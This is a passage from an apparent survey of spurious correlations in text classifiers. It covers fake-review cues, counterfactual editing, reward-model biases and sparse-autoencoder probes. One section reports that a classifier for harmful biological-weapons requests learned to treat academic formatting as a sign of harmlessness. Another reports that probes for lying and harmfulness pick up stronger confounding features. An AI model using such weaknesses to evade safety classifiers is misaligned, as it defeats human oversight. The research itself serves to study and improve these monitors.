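This contrast supports the part of the explanation about experience. The same people wrote both sets of reviews, and every review was a lie, so neither dishonesty nor personal style can account for the difference. The two sets differed in how well the writer knew the hotel and in whether the writer was told to praise or criticize it. A lack of spatial detail therefore seems to be a sign of unfamiliarity, and it fails as a sign of deception when the liar works at the hotel. Li and colleagues did not analyse city names separately. If writers also name the city as a substitute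 for details they don't have, employees should do so rarely when reviewing their own hotels and more often when reviewing competitors.

Other cues appeared in the fake reviews of both employees and crowdworkers, who exaggerated sentiment and overused "I". But researchers had asked both groups to write these reviews and given them permission to lie, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may influence the cues.

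### Reviews that Yelp filtered out

In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) looked for evidence on real fraud in reviews that Yelp had filtered out of its main listings as suspicious. They trained a classifier on the 400 positive crowdworker fakes and 400 genuine reviews, then tested it on four- and five-star Yelp reviews, both filtered and unfiltered.

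| Genuine reviews in training | Hotels in the test | Accuracy, single words |
|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor | the same 20 Chicago hotels | 52.8% |
| Yelp | the same 20 Chicago hotels | 54.5% |
| Yelp | other Chicago hotels | 52.7% |

These figures are barely better than guessing, and the classifier caught only about a third of the filtered reviews. The first row is the most striking because the hotels, city and star ratings were nearly the same as in training. Little had changed except the site and the people who wrote the suspicious reviews.

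Yelp's filter is secret, nobody confirmed that the reviews it caught were fraudulent, and some were surely honest. Wrong labels are therefore one possible defence of the cues. But when Mukherjee and colleagues trained a classifier on the Yelp reviews themselves, it was right 67.6 per cent of the time on popular hotels, compared with 87.8 per cent when they applied the same method to the crowdworker data. This suggests that the filtered reviews differ from the others in wording, but mostly not in the ways that the crowdworkers' reviews do.

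Mukherjee and colleagues infer that the crowdworkers were bad at faking, since they knew little about the hotels and had no stake in the outcome, while real fraudsters imitate genuine reviews more closely. They also argue that the labels are mostly trustworthy because filtered reviews tend to come from accounts that behave oddly, for instance by posting many reviews in one day. This second argument is weak because they themselves suspect that Yelp's filter looks for such behaviour, in which case its decisions would match the behaviour whether or not the reviews were fake.

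The study does not directly test "Chicago". The word is missing from its short list of terms that best distinguish filtered from unfiltered hotel reviews, but it is also missing from the list for the crowdworker data, where it is known to be a strong cue. The near-chance results are evidence against the cues as a set, but they leave open whether "Chicago" is still a useful cue on its own.

### Other evidence on real and machine-written fakes

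Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020), in *Fake opinion detection*, reach a similar conclusion with other data. They find that crowdsourced fakes differ significantly from fakes published online, and that a model's success on the crowdsourced ones depends much more on how closely their subject matches the target reviews than on their being untrue. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) goes further, arguing that artifacts of data collection explain most reported successes in detecting lies from text. In its own collections, which count a text as deceptive if the writer doesn't believe its claims, the usual cues had almost no correlation with deception. This seriously challenges general theories of lying, but it is less of a challenge to the explanation of "Chicago", because a person can argue for something they don't believe without inventing any memories.

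The crowdworker data still has some value because it resembles some real fraud. *Uncovering Crowdsourced Manipulation of Online Reviews* describes how businesses use crowdsourcing platforms to plant fake reviews, so some real fraudsters don't know the product and write for a small fee, much like the writers in the dataset. A cue that comes from these working conditions would be an artifact in a theory of deception, but it would still help catch this kind of fraud, at least until the fraudsters learned about it. The computer scientist Filippo Menczer made this last point to Science News in 2011, when he described the contest between spammers and detectors as an arms race.

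Language models are now a cheaper source of fakes. *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text across Culture* (2025) asked open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to write deceptive texts, including reviews, in several languages. The texts only partly matched the known cues of human deception, and the models used much the same cues whatever the culture or context. The explanation of "Chicago" may not apply to these fakes, even though a language model has never stayed in a hotel, because the model may have read thousands of reviews of the hotel and can mention the lobby fireplace as easily as the city. Comparing machine-written fakes with human-written genuine reviews would also repeat the old mistake, because a classifier could succeed by recognizing machine prose, and honest guests may also use language models to write their reviews.

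### What would settle the matter

An experiment would be needed to test whether inventing a stay causes people to name the city. *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection* (Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson, 2022) provides a design it could follow, using product reviews. The researchers separately varied whether a review was truthful, whether its writer owned the product and where the text came from. They conclude that mixing these factors leads researchers to overestimate how well fakes can be detected.

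Each participant could write one review of a hotel where they had stayed, with a receipt as proof, and one of a hotel they had only seen online. They would submit both reviews through the same form, for the same fee and with the same request to be positive. The form would show the city's name to half of the participants.

If people named the city more often in the invented reviews, with or without the name on the form, that would strongly support Lai and colleagues' explanation. If they named it equally often in honest and invented reviews, the association in the original data must come from the source, the writers or the instructions. The experiment need not be large. If 60 per cent of invented reviews and 40 per cent of honest ones named the city, about 95 reviews of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of a significant difference at the 0.05 level, even without using the pairing.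 If the figures were 50 and 45 per cent, the same chance would require nearly 1,600 of each, but an effect that small could not explain why "Chicago" tops the list.

Testing whether the word helps to catch real fraud requires reviews known to be fake from evidence other than their wording or the account's behaviour, such as payment records or a confession. Reviews traced through a sting operation, like the one Yelp has run against businesses that buy reviews, would qualify. Researchers would compare them with reviews of the same hotels by confirmed guests, on the same site and from accounts of similar age. If city names were clearly more common in the purchased reviews, in several cities, the pattern would be genuine for this kind of fraud. If the odds ratio were close to 1 in a large sample, "Chicago" would be an artifact of how researchers collected their fakes, even if the experiment had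 shown that people who invent a stay name the city more often.

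## Editing texts to find out whether a classifier relies on a feature

The experiments proposed for "Chicago" would show whether the word correlates with fake reviews outside the original dataset, but not whether a particular classifier uses it. A classifier may ignore a word that correlates with the label because other features predict the label better, and it may use a word that has no correlation with the label, like "policy" in the refund example.

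The weights of a logistic regression show which words it uses. BERT has no such weight for each word, so researchers edit texts and measure how much its prediction changes. In an older approach, matching, researchers look for pairs of existing texts that differ in little more than the word being tested. Matching doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so it tests the correlation between the word and the label more strictly but doesn't test whether the classifier relies on the word.

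### Matching reviews that already exist

Fast-food restaurants get low ratings, so "drive-thru" predicts a negative review even though the word is neutral. A fairer test would compare reviews of fast food that contain the word with reviews of fast food that don't. Paul (2017), in *Feature Selection as Causal Inference*, does this without having to know which restaurants sell fast food:

1. For each word, train a logistic regression that estimates, from all the other words in a review, how likely the word is to appear in it. This probability is the review's propensity score.
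2. Pair each review that contains the word with one that doesn't but has a similar score.
3. Among the pairs with different labels, test whether the review with the word is the negative one more often than its partner.

The last step is McNemar's test. If b is the number of pairs in which only the review with the word is negative, and c the number in which only its partner is, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

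and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. With invented counts of 11 and 9 for "drive-thru", it is 0.2. With 45 and 5 for "terrible", it is 32. Paul's paper prints the formula with other counts, namely all the negative reviews that contain the word and all the positive partners. A word that separated every pair perfectly would then score zero. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, but if the experiments used the same counts, the rankings don't measure what they should.

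In reviews of doctors, "said" was the fifth most significant word under an ordinary chi-squared test, and it was more closely tied to negative reviews than "horrible". Paul found that people mostly write "said" when describing problems with receptionists and other office matters. Matching reviews should remove that effect, but "said" only dropped to tenth place. The matching was rough, since one published pair has scores of 0.63 and 0.50.

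Paul also trained sentiment classifiers on the top-ranked words and averaged their F1 scores over lists of different lengths. Words chosen by matching gave higher average scores than words chosen by the chi-squared test, by 0.021 on reviews of the same kind and by 0.053 on reviews of another kind, such as when a classifier trained on film reviews was tested on reviews of doctors. Most of the second gain comes from the classifier trained on film reviews, and the other two gained an average of about 0.01 on other kinds of reviews. Matching needs a separate regression for every word, so Paul dropped words found in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the texts, which excludes the rare words most likely to look predictive by chance.

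### "Spielberg" and "kevin"

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, matched single sentences instead of whole reviews. For each sentence that contains a word, they took up to five words on either side and used BERT to find the most similar context in a sentence without it. With labels coded as 1 and −1, the word's estimated effect is the average difference between the two labels:

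τ = average of (label of the sentence − label of its match)

The matched phrases "under the direction of spielberg" and "under the direction of kevin" both came from positive sentences, so this pair contributes 0. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", came from a negative one, so this pair contributes 2.

The average effect was not enough to separate spurious words from genuine ones. Some words that people called spurious had much the same τ as words like "enjoyable", often because their matches were poor. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to label words as spurious or genuine. Its inputs included τ, the similarity of the matches, τ for the five closest matches alone, and the word's weight in the original sentiment or toxicity model. Two annotators supplied the correct labels for 113 to 264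 words per dataset.

On four datasets, the word classifier's AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, where 0.5 is random guessing. When trained on one dataset and applied to another, it reached 0.70 to 0.74. Removing the words it rated most suspicious improved the sentiment model only on sentences where a suspicious word suggested the wrong sentiment, such as criticism of a Spielberg film. On those sentences, the model's AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. AUC fell by about 20 points on sentences where the words suggested the right sentiment, and performance across all sentences slowly declined as words were removed.

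A bigger problem for finding genuine patterns is that the word classifier learns from annotators' judgments of whether a word ought to decide the label, so it reproduces their intuition. On Kindle reviews, "issues" was among the five words it rated most likely to be spurious, and the annotators agreed. They would probably have called "problems" spurious too.

In a follow-up paper, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) looked for the closest match with the opposite label. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" form such a pair, and the near-identical context suggests that the adjective decides the label. Annotators agreed with 27 of the 32 words this rule picked out from film reviews and 19 of the 23 from Kindle reviews. The rule missed most of the other words that the annotators had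 marked.

The researchers then wrote new training texts by replacing these words with antonyms and reversing the label. For example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" became praise for an interesting free book. In the retrained model, the negative weight of "free" shrank from −1.41 to −0.92. Accuracy rose from 61.5 to 74.4 per cent on long film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse their sentiment, but fell from 81.6 to 74.2 per cent on the unaltered reviews. However, the procedure would shrink the weight of "free" even if readers really did dislike more of the books they got free, for instance because they download ones they would never have paid for.

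### From rules to edited texts

To test reliance, an edit has to remove the feature and leave the correct label unchanged. *UNMASK* automates the whole process, from finding suspicious patterns to editing them out. On MNLI, a collection of premise and hypothesis pairs like SNLI, it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that is true or false for any text, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never".
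2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code fits its description, and the program merges near-duplicates. This cut 625 proposals to 172.
3. Fisher's exact test, with a correction for the false discovery rate, selects patterns associated with a label in 70 per cent of the examples. They have to pass again on the other 30 per cent. The program keeps the ten that score best on a mix of odds ratio, frequency and precision.
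4. A screen looks at texts in which the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, such as a hypothesis with "never" that does follow from its premise. A pattern passes if the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often there than in texts without the cue.
5. GPT-4o rewrites texts that contain the cue so that the code becomes false and the correct label stays the same. Qwen labels the new version without seeing the old label, and GPT-4o tries again if the two disagree.
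6. The program measures the change in the predicted probability of the cue's label. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 0.01 level.

The researchers applied this to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar network with more thorough pretraining, each trained three times. The screen removed none of the ten patterns for either network, so the researchers sorted the patterns using only the edits.

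| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two shared words | follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| over half of the words shared | follows | 3.2 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| high overall word overlap | follows | 3.1 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| hypothesis much longer than premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
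| "never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| absolute words of opposite meaning | contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "there" or "is", then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "and" or "but", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | yes | no |
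| "always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Three of the ten are versions of word overlap, so BERT's nine are not all separate. Both networks had learned from the same data, so counting words in MNLI could not have revealed the difference between them.

*UNMASK* is right that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee reliance, but the last row, which it presents as proof, is poor evidence. The average drop of 7.4 points is larger than for two patterns that BERT is supposed to use. The drop wasn't statistically significant because the pattern is rare and only 27 edited pairs were available. By the paper's calculation, a test with that many pairs had a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large. About 120 pairs would have given an 80 per cent chance at the 0.01 level.

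The code for the patterns gives another reason to doubt that BERT ignores "always" followed by "never". Nearly every text that matches this pattern also matches the wider rule for absolute words of opposite meaning. Results from 47 edited pairs indicate that BERT uses the wider rule, and it is hard to see how it could do so while ignoring the narrower pattern, which has a stronger link to the label.

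### Strong words with no measured effect

The researchers also ran the program on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB, with BERT as the classifier. The patterns were lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test. BERT used none of them by the program's criteria, and the average drop in probability was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

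The edits had to keep the review positive, so the praise had to remain in some other form. The result shows that BERT doesn't need words like "excellent" as long as the rest of the review expresses the same opinion, but it may still use them when they are present. To find out, one would have to delete them without making up for the lost praise, and then the correct label might change as well.

The measure can also miss an effect. If the log-odds of "positive" fall from 6 to 4, the odds shrink by a factor of seven, but the probability drops by only 1.6 points, from 99.8 to 98.2 per cent, which is below the 3-point threshold. IMDB reviews average 231 words or word fragments and contain plenty of other evidence, so many predictions probably start near certainty. The experiment also covers only one training run of one network.

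*UNMASK* offers two explanations. An appendix suggests that the model has learned to ignore these words, while the main text argues that sentiment words express what the task measures, so there is no reason to expect the model to rely on a shortcut. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Erasing the directions associated with these patterns from BERT's internal representations lowered accuracy on IMDB from 92 to 72 per cent, although the erasure removes much more than information about the listed words.

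The second explanation fits poorly with the results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Editing out insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect there, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points and RoBERTa's by 66. An insult expresses toxicity as directly as "terrible" expresses a bad opinion, so by the same reasoning, removing it should have no effect. The results more likely differ because a single insult may be all that makes a short comment toxic, while a film review repeats its opinion in many ways.

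The insults also show that a feature a classifier relies on is not necessarily an artifact, since a toxicity classifier should respond to "idiot". The same program found that BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 43 to 52 points when edits removed words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, and those words should not make a comment toxic. The edits measure reliance in both cases, but whether a feature is an artifact depends on whether it should affect the label.

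### Does the search pay off?

If BERT relies on word overlap where it shouldn't, weakening that reliance should improve its accuracy on data where overlap misleads. HANS is a test set of such data, with many pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. BERT was right on 52.4 per cent of HANS, barely better than guessing. A small model was then trained on the detected patterns alone, and BERT was trained to learn what the small model couldn't explain, with more weight given to examples that went against the patterns. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0 per cent, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by about one point. RoBERTa started at 74.5 per cent on HANS and gained 4.1 points. These gains are better evidence of a harmful shortcut than the edits are, because they come from texts in which the usual pattern doesn't hold.

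Ways of finding patterns that need fewer resources achieved much of the same improvement. The table compares them, using the same correction method within each column. The figure for CivilComments is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

| Source of the patterns | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 52.4% | 59.0% |
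| ten words with the highest PMI | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| high-PMI words that pass the statistical filter | 60.5% | 68.2% |
| language model's proposals, unfiltered | 60.5% | 65.1% |
| *UNMASK* | 63.8% | 71.8% |

The lead on HANS is uncertain because the researchers ran the three simpler methods only once, and the results for *UNMASK* varied between training runs by about as much as its lead. The advantage on CivilComments is clearer. It arose because the language model's rules covered six of the eight identities, while the words with the highest PMI were all insults. But with a different correction method, the PMI words did better on the worst group (69.3 against 66.0 per cent).

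The editing step contributed little to these gains. One of the ten CivilComments patterns, interjections, failed a stricter test on BERT in which the edit removed only that pattern. Using only the other nine patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7 to 71.8 per cent, well within the variation between runs. The edits are worth making to find out what a classifier does, but the statistical filter may be enough if the only goal is a more robust classifier.

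### Edits that change too much

A published example shows how hard it is to remove only one property from a text. The premise describes the temples of Nepal, and the hypothesis denies that any of them take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis says that they "cannot" use this form because the style "is unknown". This one edit removed four patterns, including the negation, but the program counted the negation as removed only because "cannot" is missing from its list of negation words. A network that responds to negation in general would still respond to the negation in the edited hypothesis.

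When an edit removes several patterns, the figure for each pattern includes the whole change. The 48-point drop for racial or ethnic identifiers, for example, comes from edits that could also have removed an insult from the same comment. *UNMASK* describes its figures as upper bounds on what each pattern contributes.

Some edits also change the correct label. A reviewer who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the label, but only 45 of the 50 from MNLI had. Most of the failures were small shifts towards "neutral", as when "never" became "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier correctly lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 80 points each time, the average would fall by 8 points. That is as large as the drop shown in the table for negation, and it would occur even if the classifier didn't rely on the cue. Label changes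 can't fully explain the results, because the same edits hardly changed RoBERTa's predictions for three of the patterns that affected BERT. They may partly explain the results for the six patterns that affected both networks.

Language models also tidy up texts without being asked. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with a reward model, a network that scores answers and is used to train chatbots. They added typing errors to film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review started with one. GPT-4o corrected the errors too. In one case the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the edit, which looks like a penalty for starting with a vowel.

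They fix this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original property, then comparing the two rewrites. Neither rewrite contains typing errors, and in the example both score −5.6. Across the reviews, the double rewrite correctly gave an effect near zero no matter how many errors the researchers had added. They also tested whether review length affected a sentiment classifier. As they raised the share of long reviews that were positive, the effect estimated from a single rewrite moved away from zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed about the same.

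The correction works if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Fixing typing errors meets the first condition, but turning "never" into "rarely" does not. *UNMASK* compares each original with a single edit, so its figures include the effects of anything else GPT-4o changed. A second edit that restored the cue would be a fairly cheap improvement, since Reber and colleagues paid about 60 dollars to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

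The rules are also limited because a line of code can test for words, lengths and overlaps, but not for topic, tone or writing style. Many of the habits that distinguish crowdworkers from hotel guests probably can't be tested this way, so a search could find "Chicago" but miss the lack of first-hand detail that may explain it.

### Preference data for reward models

*UNMASK* also applied discovery alone to RewardBench2, a benchmark that pairs each question with better and worse answers. In the safety part, answers that refused a request for personal information had 161 times the odds of being the better one. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 23. In another part, answers longer than 300 words were more often the worse ones. In a part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed, which could mean either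 that no such patterns exist there or that no rule could express them.

The paper describes these findings as known biases of reward models, but it didn't test any. Refusing to hand over personal information may simply be the right answer. The finding about length also contradicts the usual complaint that reward models favour long answers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to test models. The researchers produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and asked both people and models which answer was better. People's choices provide a standard for judging whether a model's reliance on a property is a fault, which a test of reliance alone does not. Across all five properties, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39 per cent of cases.

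The reward models' strongest preference was for lists. They chose the answer with a list about 90 per cent of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them in only about 15 per cent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. The problem with jargon was barely visible in the training data, where annotators had preferred the answer with jargon 54 per cent of the time when only one of the two contained it.

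*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's choices, rather than starting from a fixed list of properties. It then filters these reasons using edited answers. In one reward model, six suspected biases remained after filtering. Filtering can show that the model responds to a property, but people still have to judge whether it should.

Correcting a model without that judgment can do harm. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples in which the answer with the suspect property was always the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists, which people had liked about as much as the models did before retraining.

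## Finding counterintuitive features inside language models

Lists of words and rules miss features such as tone and topic, so some researchers look for features in a language model's internal calculations instead. Several of the features they have found are as puzzling as "problems" or "Chicago".

### Why a probe's weights have no names

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The news classifier examined in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) has 768 activations per token. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on activations instead of word counts.

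Like a bag-of-words classifier, a probe has weights, but nobody can look up what the 300th activation means. Most activations respond to several unrelated things, and most concepts are spread over many activations. As a toy example, suppose sports talk raises two activations by 1 each, while financial talk raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. A probe for sports could give both a weight of 0.5, so that a sports text scores 1 and a financial text scores 0. Finance raises the first activation as much as sports does, so that activation doesn't stand for sports. The second has a positive weight partly because it cancels the effect of finance on the first, much as "policy" cancelled the boilerplate in the refund example.

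A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of units that are easier to read. It is a small neural network, trained without any class labels to reproduce its own input. As Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, set out, it approximates a token's activations x as

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + b

Each v is a fixed list of numbers, or direction, that belongs to one unit. Each f measures how active that unit is on this token, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

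(size of the error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The second term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most units at zero. Kerrigan and colleagues use a stricter rule that allows only 8 of 6,144 units to be active on any token. In the toy example, one unit would ideally have the direction (1, 1) and respond to sports, and another would have (1, −1) and respond to finance. The approximation is never perfect, and the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the activations. A probe may use information from the part they missed.

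### One unit, step by step

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector of AI-written peer reviews from such units. One of its strongest signs of a human author was a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop. The detector and its description of that unit came about as follows:

1. Gemma-2-2b, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to detect AI text, processes a review. The program records every token's activations at four layers.
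2. An autoencoder for each layer converts the activations into units. Unit 773 of layer 22 becomes active where a parenthesis closes just before a full stop.
3. The program keeps the unit's highest activation anywhere in the review, which gives one value per unit.
4. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty multiplies this value by a weight. Setting the unit to zero changed the log-odds by 0.745 on average, so an active unit roughly halves the odds that an AI wrote the review.
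5. A second language model reads snippets that activate the unit to different degrees and describes what they share. It then uses the description to guess how strongly other snippets activate the unit. For this unit, the guesses had a correlation of 0.85 with the real activations. The researchers dropped units with low scores.

The unit was active in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI-written ones, far too uneven a split to be chance. Another unit, for double colons after bold headings, was active in 11 human reviews and 54,293 GPT-4o reviews. The first unit could still be a dataset artifact. Every detector trained on this collection was almost perfect, including one that used only ordinary style features such as punctuation and function words. Dugan and colleagues suspect that something about the collection makes the task artificially easy.

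They argue that a formatting quirk is a fair clue to AI writing if it appears consistently in AI-written text across contexts. This is reasonable, and "ff0000" was a fair clue to spam for the same reason. But a single collection of peer reviews can't show that consistency.

### An academic-formatting unit that predicted "harmless"

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, reported an early case in 2024. The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless requests related to biological weapons. One unit that responded to requests for academic formatting had a large negative weight, so it predicted "harmless", even though formatting has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

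The unit was active in 10 to 15 per cent of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and a large majority of those prompts were harmless, so the classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data. When the researchers removed the unit and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but stayed about the same on prompts written by people. Inserting the cue confirmed that the classifiers, including one trained on plain activations, relied on it.

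A dataset artifact should behave this way. Testing removal only on the synthetic data would have given a reason to keep the unit, just as testing on held-out posts gave a reason to keep the message headers in 20 Newsgroups. The result on human prompts is less informative than it looks, because the unit is seldom active there and removing it would change little even if it were misleading. Bricken and colleagues presented the work as preliminary.

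### Removing units that look irrelevant

Marks and colleagues proposed a method called SHIFT, which uses a person's judgment to decide which units to remove:

1. Estimate how much each unit affects the classifier's performance on the training data, and keep the units with the largest effects.
2. Have a person read texts that activate each of these units and mark the irrelevant ones.
3. Set the marked units to zero whenever the classifier runs.
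4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those units still at zero.

Researchers tested SHIFT on short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Invariant risk minimization can't help here because the correlation never varies. The test data contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Of the 67 units that most affected the classifier's predictions, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.

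| Classifier | Predictions that match profession | Predictions that match gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 units removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 units removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier gets wrong most often. SHIFT used no balanced data but nearly matched a classifier trained on it.

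Critics who repeated the experiment found the task too easy to be a good test of SHIFT. Removing only ten units from the model's first stage, which looks up each token without considering its context, gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent for the worst group. The critics also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies and trained a new probe at an early layer. The new probe reached 93.7 per cent overall and 89.2 per cent for the worst group without an autoencoder. SHIFT may still be useful for features that no word list can capture, but this experiment isn't evidence for that.

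The method also depends on the judge's intuition, so it is better suited to emulation tasks than to discovery tasks.

### Which of two correlated features a model learns

In the biographies, gender and profession fitted the training labels equally well, but the original classifier mostly followed gender. Experiments from 2026 suggest that such outcomes are largely predictable. In one, the training data consisted of Spanish passages with computer code and English passages without it. The test data consisted of Spanish passages without code and English passages with it, to show whether the classifier had learned to recognize the language or the code.

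The experiments covered 37 features in 663 pairs, and each pair in both possible combinations. The outcome D for features A and B is the average log-odds on the test data, counted as positive when the classifier follows A and negative when it follows B. A single number per feature, called its feature strength s, predicted most outcomes:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Each feature has a strength, similar to a chess rating, and the difference between two strengths predicts the average log-odds in favour of the answer that the stronger feature suggests. For example, if language had a strength of 5 and code a strength of 2 (invented figures), the average log-odds would be 3, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the answer that language suggests. On pairs not used to calculate the strengths, the formula correctly predicted the winning feature 96.5 per cent of the time for probes and 92.4 per cent for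 fully fine-tuned models.

For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it shifted the average activations. Language and deliberately garbled spelling were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong, were among the weakest. A probe trained to detect lies would therefore tend to learn almost any stronger feature that always accompanied the lies in its training data. Feature strengths for fine-tuned models correlated only weakly with those for probes. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it, but hardly affected a probe.

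The main experiments used a small model and passages written for the purpose, with two features that always occurred together, whereas most real correlations are weaker. An AI system also did much of the work. The researcher who ran the project thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall picture about an 80 per cent chance of being right.

### Units compared with plain probes

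If units correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses them should need less data than a plain probe and work better on new kinds of text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets. They compared an analyst who could choose among five standard methods with one who could also choose a classifier based on units. Both always used the method that did best on validation data. Access to units slightly lowered average test performance. It didn't help when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced, and in a direct comparison, a classifier based on units did no better than a plain probe when some labels were wrong.

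Units often did worse than a plain probe when the test texts differed from the training texts. One unit identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translation, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for units on some datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair. Bricken and colleagues took the highest value of each unit and each plain activation across all tokens. This works badly for plain activations because a high value of a single one has no clear meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared units from the whole text with a plain probe on the last token, the units did better on 19.6 per cent of datasets. This fell to 8.7 per cent against a better probe that learned which tokens to weigh most heavily.

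The same doubt applies to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports that units outperformed plain probes and word counts on tasks such as detecting toxic comments. The researchers summed the units over all tokens but gave the plain probe only the last token. The transfer results don't depend on this comparison. Classifiers trained on English comments also worked on comments in Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, though not as well as classifiers trained in each language.

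Dugan and colleagues had more success with new texts. On a broad collection of AI and human writing, their fine-tuned detector fell from an F1 of 98.0 per cent on familiar data to 75.2 on a new test set. A classifier based on units from the same language model before fine-tuning scored 91.0 on the familiar data and 92.2 on the new set. But their main comparison doesn't include a plain probe on that model, so the gain may come from skipping the fine-tuning rather than from the units. A related version relied heavily on units for HTML code and software licences, which looks more like a shortcut than a sign of AI writing.

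Units did help Kantamneni and colleagues find an odd feature in another collection of human and AI texts. A unit that mostly responded to full stops separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers found the same pattern with a plain probe by running it on millions of other tokens and looking at where it responded most strongly. Units still have a practical advantage because they separate patterns that a plain probe combines into one score.

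Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones. Most of the results above fit this distinction.

### From units to hypotheses about how people write

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for studying a labelled collection of texts instead of an existing classifier. It trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of whole texts, then uses L1-penalized regression to select units that predict the label. A language model describes each selected unit, and the description becomes a hypothesis, such as "mentions plans to return to the restaurant" for positive reviews.

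A predictive unit does not guarantee a predictive description. Let S be the difference in the average label between texts with and without a property, with labels between 0 and 1. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(description) ≥ S(unit) − δ

δ = [1 − min(recall, precision)] / min(share of texts without the concept, share with the unit inactive)

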